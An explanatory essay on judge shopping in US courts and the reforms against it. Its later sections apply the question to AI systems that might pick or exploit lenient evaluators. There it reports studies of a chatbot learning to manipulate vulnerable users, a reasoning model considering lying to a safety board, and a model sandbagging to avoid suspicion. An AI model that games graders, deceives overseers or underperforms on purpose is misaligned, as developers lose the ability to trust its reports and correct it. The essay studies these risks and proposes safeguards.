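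The judiciary's rules committee considered the idea, but in October 2024 some of its members doubted that they had the authority. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024) reported that court officials had privately signalled they would not go ahead. Its sources for this were Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and one unnamed person. Roy had threatened to vote against a bill creating new judgeships unless the judiciary abandoned the effort, which gave the courts a reason to stop.

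### The case against district-wide draws

The main legal objection to the policy is that Congress left case assignment to each district. Senators Mitch McConnell, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis (2024) raised it in a letter to chief judges two days after the policy was announced. They cited the statute on dividing a court's work, which leaves the division to "the rules and orders of the court". They also argued that a failed bill to require random assignment, introduced in 1999, would have been unnecessary if the law already required it.

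This is a good argument against treating the policy as binding, but it doesn't show that a district would be wrong to adopt it. Tillis himself had complained in 2021, along with one other senator, that patent cases were concentrated in single-judge divisions. Someone can consistently oppose judge shopping and believe that only Congress may forbid it. But the policy's opponents in Congress, including Roy, also resisted a binding rule from the judiciary, which left districts free to do nothing.

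The practical objection to assigning cases randomly across a district is distance. Divisions exist so that people in thinly populated areas don't have to travel far to court. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that judges based in Dallas can't be expected to travel hundreds of miles for random cases, and that video hearings are not always an adequate substitute. Godbey added that a jury trial would have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed, since the parties are entitled to jurors from there. A judge from another division would therefore have to travel to the trial.

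These burdens are real in ordinary civil cases but much smaller in the suits the policy covers, because judges rather than juries decide whether to grant an injunction, and many challenges to a regulation depend on legal arguments and documents. Mead also observes in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that nobody had suggested Texas was filing in remote divisions for convenience.

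Nobody seems to have known how many cases the policy would affect. Northern Texas received 5,279 civil cases in 2023, but the published statistics don't show what remedy plaintiffs sought. The law professor Josh Blackman complained that the Conference had acted without knowing how often judges in single-judge courthouses issue nationwide injunctions. Still, if such suits are rare, assigning them by district-wide draw would require little travel.

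In 2023, the American Bar Association proposed a compromise for suits challenging state or federal laws. If a party objected within a reasonable time to the case going to a predictable judge, the court would assign it at random among all the district's judges. A local dispute could stay with the local judge if both sides were happy with that.

### Stopping a second draw

Random assignment does little to stop judge shopping if a plaintiff can file nearly the same suit several times. Suppose a district has sixteen judges, and a plaintiff likes four of them. One suit has a 25% chance of reaching one of the four. If the plaintiff files five nearly identical suits and drops all but the one with the judge they like best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. This is tempting because federal rules usually let a plaintiff withdraw a suit without permission until the defendant has formally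 responded.

Many courts return a refiled suit to the judge who had the original, so a plaintiff who withdraws a case can't get a different judge by filing it again. But because the rule covers only the same case, lawyers can try to get around it by recruiting new plaintiffs, changing some of the claims or filing in a neighbouring district.

Courts can punish lawyers for judge shopping, as they did in Alabama. In April 2022, two legal teams challenged a state law against giving puberty blockers and hormones to transgender minors. When both suits ended up with Judge Liles Burke, the lawyers withdrew them. One team soon filed a new suit with different plaintiffs, but that also ended up with Burke. In 2023, a panel of three federal judges found that eleven of the lawyers had tried to get around random assignment. Burke reprimanded three of them in February 2025 and fined one $5,000.

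The proceedings took almost three years. Lawyers are normally allowed to withdraw a suit early, so the judges had to question them about their private discussions to establish why they had done it. Sanctions may deter other lawyers, who have reputations to protect, but they are too slow and expensive to use against every suspicious withdrawal. Mead cites a Michigan ruling that even a step within the rules can breach a lawyer's ethical duties if its only purpose is to get a more favourable judge. Yet Texas's lawyer was not sanctioned after telling a judge that the state had filed in Victoria because of its experience with him. In practice, lawyers have taken a greater risk by trying to avoid a randomly assigned judge than by filing where judges are not randomly assigned.

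### The related-case exception

Almost every system of random assignment has an exception for related cases. If two suits raise the same issues, having one judge hear both saves work and avoids contradictory rulings. But the exception also lets a plaintiff who has drawn a favourable judge keep that judge for later related suits. A plaintiff who has drawn an unfavourable judge can present the next suit as unrelated and hope for a better draw.

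Texas used both parts of this strategy in its suits against the Biden administration. In Waco, the exception let patent owners with older suits keep getting cases assigned to Albright after the 2022 order. Everyone involved could defend these assignments as efficient, so the exception weakened the reform without anyone having to break a rule.

A court can limit judge shopping by letting the judge who drew the new case decide whether to pass it on, as happened when Texas failed to move its suit to Kacsmaryk. A bill that Senator Eric Schmitt introduced in July 2026 would also let that judge pass the case to a colleague with a related one, but the court would have to publish a memorandum explaining why. The plaintiff's claim that the cases were related would only be a suggestion, and outsiders could use the memoranda to check whether a particular judge was accumulating related cases.

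### Fixing the judge by rule instead of by lot

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids removing anyone from the jurisdiction of their "lawful judge", the one whom general rules designated before the case arose. A committee of judges at each court adopts a plan for the coming year that assigns cases by criteria such as subject, the first letter of a party's surname or the order of arrival. The committee can change the plan during the year only for a few reasons, such as overload or a judge's long illness.

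The principle mainly guards against governments and court presidents picking a judge for a particular case. American courts worry about this too. Mead cites a 1995 appeals court opinion that a law allowing the Environmental Protection Agency to name the judge in its own cases would raise serious constitutional doubts.

When a court assigns cases by a fixed plan, anyone can check whether it followed the plan. With a lottery, a single result is almost no evidence of whether the draw was honest. But parties can also predict assignments under a fixed plan. If cases go by the defendant's surname, a plaintiff with several possible defendants may be able to pick a judge by deciding whom to sue. If cases go by order of arrival, a lawyer who can see the queue may time the filing to get a preferred judge, as some apparently do in US bankruptcy courts. Fixed allocation therefore works best when the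 parties can't alter the facts that determine the assignment.

### Did the reforms reduce shopping?

The most direct evidence on the 2024 policy comes from *Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (Klerman and Klerman, 2026), which measured how plaintiffs chose courts when challenging the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. Both liberal and conservative plaintiffs shopped for forums, but only conservative plaintiffs shopped for judges. The limited evidence so far suggests that the 2024 policy has not curbed either practice.

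*Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, also left plaintiffs with a reason to shop for judges. It restricted injunctions protecting people who are not parties to a suit, which limits what a friendly judge can grant. But plaintiffs can still seek broad relief in other ways, such as by suing on behalf of a large class of people.

This doesn't show that random draws fail. The Northern District of Texas never adopted the policy, so its continued popularity is weak evidence of what a district-wide draw would have done there. The policy also wasn't designed to stop plaintiffs from choosing between districts. Immigration is only one field, and new patterns have had little time to emerge since 2024. After the draw became compulsory in Waco, Albright's share of new cases fell sharply and many plaintiffs stopped filing there.

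It is harder to establish what happened to the patent cases. Farella Braun + Martel report that the Eastern District of Texas overtook the Western District in 2023 as the busiest court for patents. They attribute its revival partly to the Waco order and partly to Delaware's disclosure rule for litigation funding. But a court can become the busiest because its rival has lost cases, so the change in ranking doesn't show how many of Waco's missing suits were filed elsewhere and how many were never filed.

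Albright transferred to Austin in December 2024. Law360's *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* reported that he was due to leave in summer 2026 and was by then no longer the leading patent judge even in his own district. Lawyers disagreed about whether the district would keep attracting patent suits without him.

### When the whole pool is friendly

A random draw protects a defendant only if the judges in the pool differ. Suppose district A has twelve judges, ten of whom would rule for the plaintiff. District B also has twelve judges. Six of them would rule for the plaintiff, and one of those six is the only judge in a small division. A plaintiff who files in that division is certain to win. If district B starts assigning cases at random among all its judges, the plaintiff's chance there falls to 50%, but the plaintiff can file in district A instead and have an 83% chance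 of winning. A single draw from all twenty-four judges would lower that chance to 67%.

The benefit of free choice therefore has two parts. Let *a* be the plaintiff's chance with the best judge, *d* the average chance in the best district and *m* the average across all judges. Then

*a* − *m* = (*a* − *d*) + (*d* − *m*)

In the example, the 33-point benefit combines the gain from picking a judge (*a* − *d*) and the gain from picking a district (*d* − *m*), each 17 points after rounding. District-wide draws remove the first gain but leave the second. If nearly all the judges in the best district favour the plaintiff, the plaintiff keeps almost the whole benefit.

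Conservatives make this complaint about suits against the Trump administration, as in *80 percent of anti-Trump lawsuits are filed in courts ruled by Democrat* (2025), from the conservative magazine The Federalist. The figure needs some caution, because there are ordinary reasons to file suits against the federal government in Washington, but the concern is reasonable. The Brennan Center for Justice replies that choosing a pool of judges is like a prosecutor striking some people from a randomly selected jury, whereas choosing a judge is like placing people on it. Mead also considers the two different in kind. In the example, however, they differ in degree, and the difference shrinks as the judges in the pool become more alike.

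Klerman and Klerman recommend a nationwide random draw for suits of national importance, which would remove both parts of the benefit. Congress has already provided for a random choice among appeals courts when several parties challenge the same federal regulation in different ones. A nationwide draw among trial judges would be more disruptive, since a plaintiff in Maine might have to argue before a judge in Hawaii. Someone would also have to decide which suits were important enough, and plaintiffs could try to frame their cases to qualify or to avoid qualifying.

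### The position in late 2026

The Northern District of Texas still assigns cases by division. *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (KERA News, September 2026) interviewed Mattathias Schwartz, a New York Times reporter who had examined how the Trump administration uses the district. Conservative groups had long filed there, and the Justice Department was increasingly doing the same, which gave Reed O'Connor, now the district's chief judge, considerable influence over national policy. Schwartz noted that the administration criticises individual judges for blocking national policies when it loses, but complains much less, if at all, when a North Texas judge uses similar power in its favour.

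When Texas was suing the Biden administration, the federal government asked judges to give up such cases. It now benefits from judge shopping, so it has less reason to want reform. The Federal Trade Commission has since renewed the debate by suing a transgender health organisation in a Texas district that Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* describes as friendly to conservatives.

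Members of both parties say they want to end judge shopping, but their bills differ in how much choice they would leave litigants. U.S. Senator Schmitt's *BOASBERG Act* (2026) is named after James Boasberg, a judge in Washington, D.C., whom Schmitt calls a "rogue judge". It would require courts to assign all civil cases at random and forbid parties, lawyers and judges from influencing the assignment. Lawyers who tried could face sanctions, including dismissal of the case. Courts would also have to keep secret which judge is on call for emergencies, so that nobody could time an urgent request to reach a particular judge.

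Near the end of the same section, however, the bill preserves courts' power to assign a division's cases to "1 or more judges". If a court assigns them all to one judge, random assignment has no effect. A court could argue that the general ban on selecting a judge overrides this clause, but the court in Amarillo could just as well argue that the clause permits its present system. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reports that court observers doubted a Senate Republican's proposal, apparently this one, would make much difference.

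The bill would also remove a trial judge from a case whenever the Supreme Court reversed the judge's decision, even in part, or put an order on hold while the case continued. Another judge from the district would then be chosen at random. This might make judges more careful, but it would also give a losing party another reason to seek emergency help from the Supreme Court, since success would bring a new judge as well as immediate relief.

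A narrower House bill from April 2025 would require plaintiffs who want a nationwide injunction to file in a division with at least two active judges, according to LegisTrack's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2025). CRS describes another approach, which caps the probability of getting any one judge, for example at one in two or one in three. A stricter cap of 25% would need at least four judges for each division's cases, some of whom could come from neighbouring divisions. The table compares these rules for a plaintiff who wants one particular judge in a district of sixteen.

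| Rule | Highest chance of getting that judge |
|---|---|
| Assignment within a single-judge division | 100% |
| BOASBERG Act, if courts may still give a division to one judge | 100% |
| At least two active judges in the division | 50% if they share cases equally, otherwise more |
| Cap of one in three | 33% |
| Cap of 25% | 25% |
| Equal district-wide draw | 6.25% |

A minimum number of judges is weaker than a cap because a court could have two judges and still send 95% of the cases to one. Capping each judge's share at 25% prevents this and requires less travel than a district-wide draw. But if four judges with similar views shared a division's cases equally, the court would satisfy the cap and the plaintiff would still be sure of a sympathetic hearing.

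*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (University of Pennsylvania Law Review, 2026) argues that reforms limited to particular courts or areas of law will not end judge shopping, because too many litigants have discovered its benefits. It suggests that the only realistic solution may be to give both sides some choice of judge. Each side could, for example, strike names from a list. Suppose a plaintiff would have a 90% chance of winning before one judge, 60% before another and 30% before a third. If the defendant strikes the first and the plaintiff strikes the last, the case goes to the middle judge. Judges who tried to attract plaintiffs would then get fewer cases, because defendants would strike their names. But striking names would barely help the defendant if every judge on the list favored plaintiffs, with chances of, say, 90%, 88% and 86%.

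## Do AI systems find and exploit lenient evaluators?

An AI can drift toward lenient overseers only if overseers differ in leniency, and judge models differ a lot. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they differ when grading university-level mathematical proofs.

Five AI systems attempted 272 problems in ten fields, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two experts on each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, meaning it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation. The table compares three judge models with the experts. The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.

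| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

An AI with a flawed proof would roughly double its chance of approval by choosing Llama 4 Maverick as its judge instead of GPT-5.2 Pro. With a sound proof, it would gain only about 6 percentage points. An AI that does bad work therefore gains much more from choosing its judge.

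The table also shows why pass rates are a poor guide to leniency. DeepSeek-V3 passed slightly more of the flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did, but its overall pass rate was the closest to the experts' because it also rejected many sound proofs.

Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts, often because they penalised steps that a specialist would take for granted. An agent that could choose a judge model for each proof could exploit these differences.

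### Does the leniency persist in newer evaluators?

Newer models have replaced the seven that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, so the exact error rates in that study are out of date, but later work has also found differences between models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used three judge models to score how well AI systems predicted the behaviour of software environments. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest in all seven domains. The three judges still ranked the AI systems in almost the same order (rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99), probably because each could compare the predictions with what had actually happened.

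A developer who uses one judge model to compare several AI systems can ignore how lenient the judge is, as long as its leniency affects every score equally. Leniency matters if each system can pick its own judge, because a worse system could then get a higher score by picking a more lenient one.

Stronger models may be stricter. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models scored one another's answers, and those that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685). According to the paper, this doesn't show that the stricter models were more accurate. Human reviewers who use AI may be more lenient. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. After they controlled for the quality of the papers, they found that reviews written with AI help were more lenient in general. Without that control,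 those reviews had seemed especially lenient towards papers written with AI help.

Evaluating an agent's actions is harder than evaluating a finished answer, because a polite conversation can hide a serious mistake. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though company policy forbade it. A judge model that read the conversation passed the agent, but the benchmark's own scoring failed it because the final state of the database was wrong.

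The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge model passed 929 of them (92.3%). Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations. After weighting the sample to represent all the conversations, Im estimated that the judge model wrongly passed the agent's handling of the task in 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed it in 1.8%. When the judge model evaluated the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. An agent in training could learn such a consistent bias more easily than one that varied.

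This judge model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. The strongest judge in the study did better, but still passed 6 of 11 cases in which the agent had changed the database when it should have changed nothing. When it was given the company's policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the human labellers had approved. Im reports that a simple rule, which checked whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change, also caught all 11. This is unsurprising, because an unexpected change was part of the definition of those cases. The human labels are also uncertain, especially on whether the agent had followed the policy, a question on which the two labellers often disagreed.

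*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that wrong approvals are more dangerous than wrong rejections, because they can hide a broken agent from its developer and favour bad behaviour during training.

### Instructions and memories that change strictness

The same model can be strict or lenient depending on its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded each student independently, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers gave AI graders a short introduction telling them to be harsh, to award the lowest score they could defend, and never to give partial credit for code that did not run correctly.

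With these instructions, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had an average error of at least 8 points. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. The sentences about withholding credit caused most of the error, while swapping "harsh" for "fair" made little difference. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also became stricter, but stayed within the usable range on this exam.

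Lenient instructions can do similar harm. On a second exam, in machine learning, they raised the average error of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 4.3 to 8.3 points out of about 65, almost entirely by making its marks too high. But on the computer-vision exam, the same instructions nearly halved its error, because it had been too strict before. So you can't tell from the wording alone whether an instruction will make a grader more accurate. An agent that writes its own review requests could try several wordings and keep the one that gets the most approvals.

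By contrast, Gonzalez and colleagues found that a stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof, barely changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.67 with this rubric and 0.69 with the other. This may be because the rubric changed what counted as a mistake, whereas the exam instructions changed how many marks to deduct for one. Training can also make graders less sensitive to their instructions. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 graded answers, harsh instructions changed the models' average error by no more than 0.32 points.

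Earlier conversations can also affect a model's strictness. Some AI systems keep notes between sessions, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when these notes come from an emotional conversation. In one condition, a user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness. The model, one of five versions of Anthropic's Claude, wrote a note, then read it in a new session and evaluated the user's work.

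The notes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss errors in 29.3% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 21.8%, up from 15.6%. All five models also became more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems if it was supposedly the user's. Notes from users who had suffered because of careless feedback had the opposite effect. With these, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

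Liang and colleagues tested notes about human users, but an AI that works with the same reviewing model for a long time might influence it similarly. For example, the AI might describe the trouble an earlier rejection caused, and the reviewer might record this as a reason to be gentler.

### The chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

Differences in leniency matter only if an AI can detect and act on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is the clearest demonstration that training can teach this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful answers, and it learned to give harmful answers only to those users.

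The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the chatbot talked to many of these simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained it to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, using an algorithm called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons. The next round used the updated chatbot, and training continued until the ratings stopped improving.

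At first, every user would reward harmful behaviour if it pleased them. The researchers tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
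- **Politics:** the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but the researchers had slanted the experiment towards this result by designing users who would reward it. In a more realistic test, they made only a small minority of the users vulnerable.

This version used the therapy conversations, and as few as 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which might suggest that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the vulnerable users and behave properly with nearly everyone else. It could still do this when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could learn to recognize them by other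 cues.

Because the 2% would have disapproved of sound advice and the other 98% would have disapproved of encouragement, a chatbot could please both groups only by telling them apart. An AI with one lenient overseer among many could likewise do careless work for that one and careful work for the others. Its average approval rate would look normal, and most of its overseers would have no reason to complain.

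Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data, although it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. Having another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

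Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Such tests rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would need to test the chatbot on conversations like those it was trained on.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It rarely wrote explicit plans to manipulate people for harmful ends. This fits a habit that training reinforced and the chatbot justified afterwards, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

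The experiment is only partly about choosing an overseer, because the chatbot could change how it treated users but not which users it met. Williams and colleagues also point out that AI systems usually know nothing about the paid raters who evaluate them, so they can exploit weaknesses that raters share but not those specific to one rater. An exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about their views. A coding agent that sees its reviewers' names has more information about its evaluators than most AI systems have had in training.

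### Have newer models done the same?

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. But nobody appears to have published a replication with models from 2025 or 2026.

In a related study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons before it answers. They rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were written in plain language. After 60 training steps, it gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the maths format, up from 8%. Its answers to plain requests barely changed.

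The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow a set of rules, including one against causing harm. This slowed the change but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, these versions gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths requests, and after 120 steps they did so as often as the original model. In 92% of those harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

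So even after training against misbehaviour, newer models can still learn to misbehave only when a certain cue is present. But here the researchers deliberately set different rewards for the two formats, and the cue was the wording of the request, not the identity of the evaluator. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, had to find the lenient raters among many others.

### What real users rewarded

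On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model's training had relied too much on approval from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape the model. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the ratings weakened the influence of the other reward models used in training. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly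 off, but OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials.

Those trials were a weak safeguard, because they also relied on users' immediate reactions. If users like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a trial that measures whether they like the model. A developer who suspects that an overseer is lenient needs a check that doesn't share the overseer's weakness.

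The update shows that approval from real people can push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but it is not evidence that the model sought out lenient raters. OpenAI chose whose ratings to use and how much weight to give them, and its account describes a general shift in behaviour, with no sign that the model singled out the users easiest to please.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from its users. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot began to say "bye" more often (in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72%, in the most strongly trained version) and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It had learned when people tend to approve, which has little to do with how good an answer is.

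### Models that reason about their graders

Recent models sometimes write about how someone might be evaluating them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined this in versions of the reasoning model o3 saved during training to improve its abilities, before any safety training. As that training went on, o3 reasoned more often about rewards, graders and monitoring, even in some tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed.

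In one test, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that the board could not check them and wrote "So we can lie", but then wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets. In another test, it considered breaking a rule against using code, but decided to obey because someone would be able to see if it used code. In both cases, o3 considered what an overseer would notice when deciding what to do.

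Such reasoning seems to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies to the public. These rates include only reasoning that the models wrote down. In one test, safety training cut the share of o3's answers with this reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

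They stress that the reasoning is not harmful in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare during the training they studied. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published transcripts support the researchers' claims. The models can also be wrong about who is evaluating them. They often used the name "Redwood", after the research organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. A model this confused would struggle to identify a lenient overseer by reasoning, but it could still learn from experience which choices lead to approval.

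A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether beliefs about a grader change what a model does. The researchers trained two copies of the same version of o3 on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then received coding tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

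When two copies of a version from late in training were compared, the one that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the one that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's supposed preference had more influence later in training.

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law.

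This is the closest evidence so far that an AI will side with one authority over another because of what it expects to be rewarded for. But o3 was deciding whose wishes to follow and had no say in who graded it. The versions tested lacked the safety training that released models get, and they learned about the grader from documents written for the experiment. An AI choosing a reviewer would instead have to work out the reviewers' standards from their verdicts, names or past comments.

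Højmark and colleagues also collected reports from developers and testers of other models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A version of Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers to a test, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. Behaviour like this could make a preference for lenient overseers hard to detect, since an AI that expects someone to monitor its choices could sometimes pick a strict overseer to avoid suspicion.

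### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have offered an AI system a choice of overseers and recorded which ones it picked. Existing studies show that evaluators differ and that models can adapt to people or graders they did not choose. Training might also teach a model to choose lenient overseers, but this prediction has not been tested directly.

The test would not be difficult to build. A model could solve problems with known answers, such as maths questions or coding tasks with reliable tests, and then send each solution to one of three overseers. To control the overseers' leniency, researchers could have a program check each solution and introduce errors into the verdicts at fixed rates. All three overseers might approve 95% of correct solutions, while the strict one approved 10% of incorrect solutions, the middle one 40% and the lenient one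 75%. GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick approved flawed proofs at rates close to 40% and 75%, respectively.

The model would see only the overseers' names and learn from their verdicts. The researchers would record how often the model picked each overseer at regular intervals during training. The table shows the expected results if the model's choices shift as in the earlier three-overseer illustration and the quality of the work stays the same.

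| Share of solutions that are incorrect | Picks the lenient overseer after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 90% |
| 30% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 40% | 46% |

A model that seldom makes mistakes would drift slowly, because the overseers treat correct work alike. The researchers should include tasks that the model often gets wrong. Even in the last row, the change after five rounds would be easy to detect with 1,000 recorded choices, because the expected rise from one third is about 6 percentage points and chance would typically move the result by only about 1.5. But separate training runs can turn out differently, so the experiment would need several.

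If the model chose the lenient overseer more often over time, that alone would not show that leniency was the cause, since the model might prefer a name or the first item in a list. The researchers should therefore reassign the names and list positions in each run. They should also run a version in which the overseers still give verdicts but a separate, accurate check decides the reward. If leniency causes the increase, the increase should disappear in this version.

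The researchers could also compare which overseers the model chooses for its correct and incorrect solutions. If it sends everything to the lenient overseer, it has learned which one approves most often. Sending only its doubtful work there would be more worrying, because the model could then keep a good record with the strict overseers. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, a small model, learned to treat people selectively, but in the overseer experiment the model would also have to judge its own work.

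Without known answers, the researchers would need another way to tell whether approved work was good. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable method. Every 20 training steps, the judge model used in training and a stronger one from a different family grade the same answers to new questions. If the training judge's scores become increasingly generous compared with the stronger judge's, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so known answers would be better for a first experiment.

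The model may also realise that the researchers are testing it. Højmark and colleagues examined models' reasoning and found one model that said it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, and another that treated a stated grader preference as a trap. If a prompt announced that one overseer was lenient, a model might likewise pick the strict one to look good. This would be less likely, though still possible, if the model learned which overseer was lenient from their verdicts during training.

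A result of no drift could also be misleading, because training can reinforce only choices that the model makes. A model that always picked the first overseer on the list would never discover that another was more lenient. The researchers could address this by having the model choose at random for a while at the start. If its choices still did not drift towards the lenient overseer, even though it often made mistakes and the verdicts determined its reward, that would be evidence against the prediction.

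## Would random assignment of overseers work for AI feedback?

A developer can take the choice of overseer away from an AI without first proving that the AI would abuse it. If someone else picks the overseer at random, the AI gains nothing by preferring a lenient one. The toolkit for training AI agents described in *AgentTune* (2026) already does a small part of this. It picks the judge model's prompt at random on each call, so that an AI can't fit its answers to one fixed prompt. But the judge is mainly meant for evaluation, and varying the prompt does not vary the model behind it.

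### A workable procedure

For the coding agent that needs one approval, a full procedure could have five steps:

1. **Fix the pool.** Before the work exists, someone other than the agent decides who may review it.
2. **Take the submission.** The agent hands in a final version and can't change it while it waits.
3. **Make the draw.** A program that the agent can't access picks a reviewer at random from the whole pool.
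4. **Record it.** The log shows the version, the pool, the draw, the verdict and the reason for it.
5. **Allow no redraw.** The verdict stands, and any revised version goes back to the same reviewer.

Choosing the pool of overseers needs the most care, because a random draw can't pick anyone better than the people in it. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers automatically. Its developers recruited human reviewers through an open call, selected 88 volunteers by research area, academic standing and reviewing experience, and asked each to review about five to ten papers.

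The random draw for a reviewer has to happen after the agent submits its work. Otherwise the agent could wait to submit until the lenient reviewer's turn, much as bankruptcy lawyers can time a filing. The draw also has to include every reviewer in the pool, even those who are asleep. If it included only those on duty, an agent that submitted at 3 a.m., when one reviewer was working, would in effect have picked that reviewer.

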